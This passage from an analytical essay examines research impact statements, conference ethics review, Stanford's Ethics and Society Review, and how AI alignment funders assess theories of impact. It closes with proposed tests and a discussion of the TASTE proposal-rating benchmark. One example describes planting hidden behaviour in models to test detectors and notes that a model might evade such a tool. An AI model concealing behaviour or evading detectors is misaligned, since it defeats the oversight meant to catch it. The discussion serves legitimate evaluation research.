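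This sentence is officially approved and openly boilerplate. Authors spend a few seconds on it instead of an hour inventing uses for a theorem, and readers know immediately that they can skip it. The drawback is that an author who thought hard and found nothing worth mentioning writes the same sentence as one who never thought about it.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many papers use the standard opt-out sentence. A count would be easy because the wording is fixed and accepted papers are public. A share far above the 10% who opted out at NeurIPS in 2020 would suggest that making it easy to opt out reduces the number of authors who engage with the question.

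ICML asks reviewers about each paper's negative societal impact, according to the review form in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), so someone probably at least skims the statement. Reviewers can also flag a paper for concerns such as discrimination, privacy or harmful applications. But authors needn't fully address speculative misuse of a general-purpose method, according to ICML's *Research Ethics* page. At both ICML and NeurIPS, ethics reviewers only advise, and the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. NeurIPS rejected one paper on these grounds in 2021.

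### What authors do after an objection

An ethics flag puts more pressure on authors than a blank impact statement section because a reviewer has raised a particular problem. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) tested whether authors change their research after a flag. Earlier work, including David Liu and colleagues' 2022 study of discussions in the 2021 NeurIPS ethics review, had not examined this.

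Nishi and colleagues used ICLR, another large AI conference, because it publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. They found 2,498 submissions that reviewers had flagged, of which 1,857 were later rejected or withdrawn. They matched 446 of those to a later public version and compared the two texts.

| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
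| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Research methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Some teams among the 76 removed people's identifying details, obtained consent or added safety tests. The researchers read 25 cases more closely and noticed that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

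The 17% figure doesn't measure how often flags work. The study left out accepted papers, and three-quarters of the rejected or withdrawn papers had no matched resubmission. Some authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag, which would be the largest effect a flag could have. But some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for reasons unrelated to the flag.

Some authors who changed nothing may not have been at fault. Usually only one of three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, and in six of the 25 cases the team was already following the practice in question. Only three of the 25 authors invited to an interview accepted, and one of them compared peer review to a "coin flip".

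### Stanford asks before the research starts

When a reviewer objects to a team's data collection methods, the team has usually already collected the data. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) raises such concerns before the project is funded. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the ESR's first year, when it worked with a Stanford institute that funds AI research.

Applicants write a page or more about the risks their project poses to society, groups within it and the rest of the world. They must also explain how they will reduce those risks. The review's organisers added the second requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

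The institute first chooses on merit the proposals it would like to fund. At least two academics then read each of these, one from a related field and one with a different perspective, and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The whole panel discusses the most difficult projects and decides which applicants have to respond. The institute doesn't release any money until the process is complete.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It sent back all six of the large ones and ten of the 35 small ones, three of them more than once, and eventually supported all 41.

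One of the large projects was a system of AI tutors. The panel asked how the team would keep the tutors from replacing teachers and whether the data would represent all kinds of students. It also warned that software rewarded for keeping students enrolled might concentrate on those easiest to keep. The team promised to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, test it with diverse groups and work with experts on fairness in education.

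In a survey answered by researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects, 58% of respondents said the process had influenced their project's design. Interviews with 16 researchers suggested a smaller effect. Four could name something concrete they had changed, and two of those changes were significant. One engineering team was reorganising its project on sensors in buildings to make privacy the main research question. Six others expected the process to influence work that had barely begun. Five reported no change, and one said the advice came too late because the data had already been collected.

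These are the researchers' own accounts, and the people who created the review also published the evaluation, although they had outsiders do the interviews. Some applicants had chosen the programme because it included an ethics review, so they may have been unusually receptive. The evaluation also took place too early to show whether anyone kept their promises, which Stanford planned to check through annual grant reports.

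### Does a reader make the difference?

Stanford's applicants don't seem to have spent much longer writing their statements than the NeurIPS authors did. One engineer described a two-hour session spent thinking up bad uses for the technology, so that the team wouldn't be "embarrassed by not having thought about obvious downstream harms" when the panel read the statement. At NeurIPS, a statement went to a panel only if somebody flagged the paper.

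The panel also raised ethical issues that applicants had missed in 26 of the 35 small projects, including 18 of the 25 that it passed without requiring a response. If Stanford had only collected and filed the statements, most of these teams would have started work without hearing about those issues.

But conversation alone can't explain the difference. The ICLR authors also heard from a reader and often argued with them at length, but mostly left their research unchanged. Stanford's panel also had the advantage of reviewing projects while they were still easy to change, and applicants couldn't get funding until the panel was satisfied. No study has varied the timing, the money and the discussion separately, so we can't tell how much each matters.

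A large conference couldn't copy the Stanford review, which needed 82 readings to give each of 41 proposals two readers. NeurIPS received more than 9,400 papers in 2020 and would have needed about 19,000 readings. Nishi and colleagues suggest an approach that takes less work, in which authors who resubmit a paper disclose, in confidence, any earlier ethics flag and how they responded. They also propose an early ethics submission, before teams have finished their experiments, though that would add back some of the work.

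### Was one year a fair trial?

Defenders of the NeurIPS statements see them as a first attempt that the field could learn from. Ashurst and colleagues argue that one year, in which authors had few examples and very little official guidance, is not enough to judge the idea's full potential. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) describes impact statements as a positive step towards accepting responsibility for AI, and as a kind of layman's guide to new technology. It also notes that the idea was spreading. In 2022, the computer vision conference CVPR said it "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work in concrete terms.

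The defence is reasonable but limited. Stanford improved its form after seeing how the first applicants answered it. NeurIPS could have done the same, but it dropped the separate statement before authors could learn from the first 1,898.

But practice doesn't help much without feedback. Many UK impact plans were still generic after a decade. Authors might have learned little more than the format from a second year of NeurIPS statements. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process, so it could have sent comments to a random sample of authors and checked whether they wrote better statements the following year.

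## What does this record predict for funders of alignment research?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Its funders usually want a theory of impact, an explicit account of the steps from a project to a desired outcome, such as a lower risk of an AI catastrophe. Judging by public science funding, they will learn little from a written theory that nobody checks, and probably more by questioning the applicant. But these funders differ from NSF and the UK councils in ways that make some past failures less likely and others worse.

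### What funders ask for

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, spends far more than the other funders compared below. It committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

Most of that money doesn't start with an application. Staff look for projects themselves and rarely fund unsolicited proposals, according to Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding*. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, from MATS, a fellowship programme that places people with the funder, describes staff assessing how important, neglected and tractable a possible project is and pitching neglected work to researchers. In such cases the funder has a theory of impact before anybody applies.

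Coefficient Giving does run some open calls. Project Tailwind, for people founding new AI safety organisations, is open now. According to the funder's *Frequently Asked Questions*, founders need a "compelling theory of change", which is philanthropists' usual term for a theory of impact. An earlier call for technical research, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), listed 21 topics, starred the funder's favourites and described two scenarios that worried the funder. Applicants began by submitting 300 words.

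The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project with a coalition of companies, charities and other governments. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, and the institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, according to its page *The Alignment Project*. The institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives the rules for that round. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, ran its own call in 2026 and joined Google DeepMind and others in a second one, on risks from many AI agents interacting. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes the second call.

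| Call | What applicants must explain about impact | Length | How it counts | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, 2025 (Open Philanthropy) | If asked, how the project relates to the two scenarios | 300 words for the whole first stage | Staff judgement | Not stated |
| Project Tailwind, open (Coefficient Giving) | A theory of change | No limit stated; then a short pitch meeting | Staff judgement | Renewal if the work is going well |
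| Alignment Project, 2025 (UK AI Security Institute) | Why the problem matters, and "pathways for impact" | Within two 500-word answers | Part of one of five criteria | Milestone reports and a final report |
| Trustworthy AI, 2026 (Schmidt Sciences) | A "plausible argument" that the work will reduce risks | No limit stated | Part of one of six considerations, judged together | Yearly renewal |
| Multi-agent safety, 2026 (Cooperative AI Foundation) | How success would help people understand or control the risks | No limit stated | One of eight considerations, judged together | Yearly renewal |

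The EU sets a pass mark for impact, but none of these calls does. Smaller funders can be even less strict. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* states a preference for a clear theory of change but allows grants where the case is vaguer.

The later checks are stricter than anything NSF did about broader impacts, but they mostly concern whether a team has done the work it proposed. A team could pass them all and still produce something that no AI developer ever uses. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) ties each year's money to progress towards the team's own goals. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* does require a final report on "overall impact", but projects last a year by default, and few benefits would be visible by then.

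### How the setting differs from public science funding

Alignment funders' main advantage over the NSF is their expert staff. Many NSF staff were unsure how to assess broader impacts, whereas an alignment grantmaker often knows the field well enough to ask for a particular experiment. But experts also tend to favor what they know. Open Philanthropy admitted that its 2025 list of topics was biased towards areas its evaluators were familiar with.

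Many applicants want to prevent the same catastrophe as the funder, which should also give them less reason to write things they don't believe. They may still be far too hopeful about their own projects, and a sincere overestimate is harder to spot than a cynical one. Coefficient Giving warns founders that experts in the field disagree on fundamental assumptions. People who agree about the goal may therefore disagree completely about which research would help.

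When one organisation has most of the money, applicants gain more by learning its preferred arguments, and a researcher it misjudges has fewer places to go. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about ten times what the Long-Term Future Fund, a well-known source of small grants, gave away between 2017 and its closure that month. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which Giving What We Can had also relied on, is closing too. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator, which makes decisions quick but leaves few chances to catch an error.

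Good applicants are also scarce, according to Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. It reports that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they want to fund. Impact scores help less when funders accept a larger share of applicants. If scores correlate with true benefit at 0.2, picking the highest-scoring fifth of applicants raises the average benefit by 0.28 standard deviations, but picking the top half raises it by only 0.16. A funder short of applicants may gain more by suggesting better projects than by ranking the ones it receives.

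AI developers can adopt a new safety test within months, so a funder of alignment research may see whether anyone uses its research much sooner than a funder of basic biology would. But it may also have less time to learn. Coefficient Giving has a team planning for the possibility that AI transforms the world within a few years, and a funder with that worry can't wait 15 years to find out which theories of impact were right.

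The last difference is the most serious, because the outcome that matters may never be observable. Suppose a set of research projects either cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9% or did nothing, and an evaluator thinks the two equally likely. If no catastrophe happens, the evaluator's confidence that the research worked should become:

0.91 ÷ (0.91 + 0.90) ≈ 50.3%

Even the best possible news would change the evaluator's estimate by only a third of a percentage point, and a catastrophe would not prove that the research had been useless. Alignment funders will therefore have to judge their grants by intermediate results, such as whether a method works and who uses it.

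### Four predictions

**Applicants will increasingly use standard wording if a funder scores their statements but never checks them.** The evidence is moderate. Both NSF abstracts and UK impact plans contained plenty of generic text. However, nobody has measured repeated wording over time, and the NSF abstracts became more specific.

Alignment applicants would probably take their standard wording from the funders. The 2025 call argued at length that the world should prepare for AI agents with human-level abilities, so an applicant proposing a monitoring method could repeat the argument in a sentence. AI writing tools make this easier, and funders disagree about how to respond. Coefficient Giving automatically filters out Project Tailwind submissions that its software identifies as AI-generated, while the multi-agent call lets applicants draft with AI. The filter may save staff time, but it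 isn't designed to catch boilerplate written by people.

**Expert reviewers will rely mainly on technical merit.** This prediction is fairly well supported for academic panels, which gave impact little weight unless the rules made them score it separately. Schmidt Sciences uses external reviewers and judges its criteria together, so it seems prone to the same problem. It lists four common weaknesses in uncompetitive proposals. Three concern focus, methods or whether a test measures what it should, and the fourth is failing to explain what would happen if the project succeeded and what people would learn if it failed. The prediction is weaker for a funder's own staff, whose job is to think about impact.

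**Researchers will relabel their work more often than they change topic, unless money is concentrated.** The evidence is weaker here because most of it comes from targeted grants, not impact statements. A professor with several other grants could present existing work on image recognition errors as AI safety. A full-time alignment researcher who depends on one funder is more likely to change topic. Grants in the 2025 call typically went up to $5 million, more than Myers's estimate of roughly $4 million for a substantial change of direction. Coefficient Giving may therefore be redirecting the researchers who depend on it, while mostly changing how others describe their work.

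Relabelling matters more to an alignment funder than it did to NSF, which wanted good science anyway. An alignment funder that pays for relabelled work gets research it didn't want.

**Questions from an informed manager will work better than essays.** This prediction has the weakest evidence of the four, largely Heilmeier's own account of DARPA and Stanford's ethics review. Arguments with reviewers changed little at ICLR, so the conversation probably has to happen while the project is easy to change, with someone who understands it and can withhold the money.

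The Alignment Project comes close to these conditions. Shortlisted applicants worked on their proposals for four weeks with an expert "research sponsor", and then a panel independent of the sponsors assessed the proposals. This separation is sensible because a sponsor who helped design a project may become fond of it. Conversation also favours confident talkers and people the manager already knows. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million towards an institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. The founder had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and a less famous applicant might have had more difficulty.

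### Is NSF the wrong comparison?

An alignment funder could object that it has to ask applicants about impact. NSF can fund excellent science and trust that some of it will prove useful, but a funder that exists to reduce one kind of risk can't choose between projects without some view of how they would reduce it. On this argument, its impact questions should be compared with the Heilmeier questions at DARPA. Schmidt Sciences pays year by year, and the UK institute pays monthly in arrears after milestone reports, so both have some of a DARPA manager's power to stop a project.

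The objection is right, so funders can't just drop the question, but they don't need a complete theory of impact from every applicant. A funder's staff can work out once why a topic matters, publish the argument for others to criticise, and ask applicants only how their project fits. The EU already does something similar when it names the intended benefit in a call for proposals.

Some funders also ask whether the research would happen without their money, a useful question that Heilmeier's list lacks. A separate fund described on the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page requires that it would not, and the multi-agent call asks applicants why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. Both requests matter because AI companies do much of the safety research themselves.

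The comparison with Heilmeier also exposes a problem, because his questions end with exams. Suppose a team wants to build a tool that reads a language model's internal activity and detects when the model is concealing something. Its theory of impact might have five steps:

| Step | Can the funder check it? |
|---|---|
| The tool works on today's models | Yes, during the grant |
| It still works on much more capable models | Partly, as new models appear |
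| AI developers use it | Yes, by asking them |
| It catches a dangerous model that other methods miss | Perhaps never |
| The developer acts on the warning in time | Only if the fourth step happens |

Someone who gives each of the five steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones succeed, should give the whole chain about a 3% chance. At 70% per step the chance is 17%, and at 90% it is 59%. Two honest applicants' estimates could therefore differ by a factor of nearly 20, and a funder would have no evidence to settle most of the difference.

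A manager can still set a good test for the first step. Another team could train ten models to hide something, mix them with ten ordinary ones, and require the tool to find at least eight of the ten that hide something, with no more than one false alarm. The 2025 call starred roughly this kind of research, in which people plant a hidden behaviour in a model and test whether safety methods catch it. For the third step, the funder can phone a developer. This would be worth doing even though the multi-agent call reasonably doesn't accept letters of support, which are easy to get.

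The exam provides little evidence about the second step, on which alignment researchers often disagree. A tool that works on today's models may fail on a model that can detect it. Nobody can yet test a tool on the future models it is meant for, whereas Heilmeier's radar team could practise on dummies under real rubble.

### Can alignment experts agree on a good proposal?

The most direct evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether AI models can judge safety research proposals. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four people assigned to each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

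The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two at least two points apart and felt strongly confident after discussion. Scores from other researchers favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time.

The 77% sounds reassuring, but it applies to pairs that somebody found easy. Before discussion or filtering, researchers comparing proposals written for the same question agreed only 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. If scores follow a bell curve, agreement can be converted into the reliability of a single reviewer:

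sin(180° × (0.53 − 0.50)) ≈ 0.09

That is below the 0.18 to 0.29 found for single reviews in Norway, but with so few comparisons, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 0.25. The task was also harder than ordinary grant review in some ways. The team had already removed weaker proposals, which makes the rest harder to rank, and the researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 of them, or six minutes each. A grantmaker deciding on $1 million would presumably take longer.

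Baig and colleagues report that discussion combined with a filter for strong confidence raised agreement from 53% to 68%. The filter seems to have mattered more than the discussion. Across all confidence levels, agreement between people in different discussion pairs was 53% before they talked and 49% afterwards. Among strongly confident judgements, it rose from 59% to 68%, but those figures rest on only 76 and 65 comparisons. Discussion didn't make the separate mock NIH panels agree either. A funder could easily copy the filter by asking reviewers how sure they are.

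The recorded discussions also count somewhat against the prediction about technical merit. About 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about matters such as how future AIs would behave or whether a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from how people weighed importance, tractability and novelty. These reviewers were clearly thinking about more than whether the experiments were sound. (In 17% of cases, somebody had simply misread the proposal.)

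These results give funders little reason to let an AI model choose grants. The team tested 19 models, and the best of them would be expected to score about 60% on 92 pairs even if all 19 had preferences unrelated to the experts'. Fable 5 may have had some skill, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned more. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model agreed with these researchers. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test can't show which of them would have reduced risk. All ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and they may share mistaken assumptions. A model trained to agree with them would learn those assumptions too.

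Evidence about later impact would have to come from old grants, and funders have published little such evidence. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants, averaging about $43,000, which would be a good sample. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, evaluated the fund as a whole in 2023 and decided to rely on it, according to its *Effective Altruism Funds*. EA Funds, which is replacing the fund with a Transformative AI Fund, promises quarterly reports that include an assessment of impact, the first due before the end of 2026. It expects most grants to yield little and a few to have enough impact to justify the rest, so the reports will be much more useful if they also cover the grants that failed. None of the funders in the table appears to have compared the theories of impact it accepted with what the projects later did.

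### What would show the predictions wrong?

Funders could test all four predictions with applications they already receive.

| Prediction | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | Remove the names from impact statements in three successive rounds. Ask experts to match each statement to one of five proposals on similar topics | Experts do as well in the third round as in the first, and far better than the 20% expected from guessing |
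| Reliance on technical merit | Have reviewers score impact and technical quality separately before they recommend anything | Impact scores predict the recommendations at least as well as technical scores do |
| Relabelling | Compare grantees' papers from two years before and after their first alignment grant, without knowing who paid for them | Most grantees with plenty of other funding move to new topics, including in papers the grant didn't pay for |
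| Conversation beats essays | Randomly give shortlisted applicants either a half-hour call with a grantmaker or two extra written pages | The projects in the written group pass their exams, and find outside users, as often as the others |

The second test needs care because reviewers who like a proposal may give it high marks for everything. If the two scores are nearly identical, the test can't show which one led to the decision.

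The fourth would be the most valuable and the hardest to run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of projects that pass, a funder would need about 93 funded projects in each group. The Alignment Project's first round had only about a third of the total needed across groups, so several funders would have to pool their calls for proposals and agree in advance on what counts as a pass.
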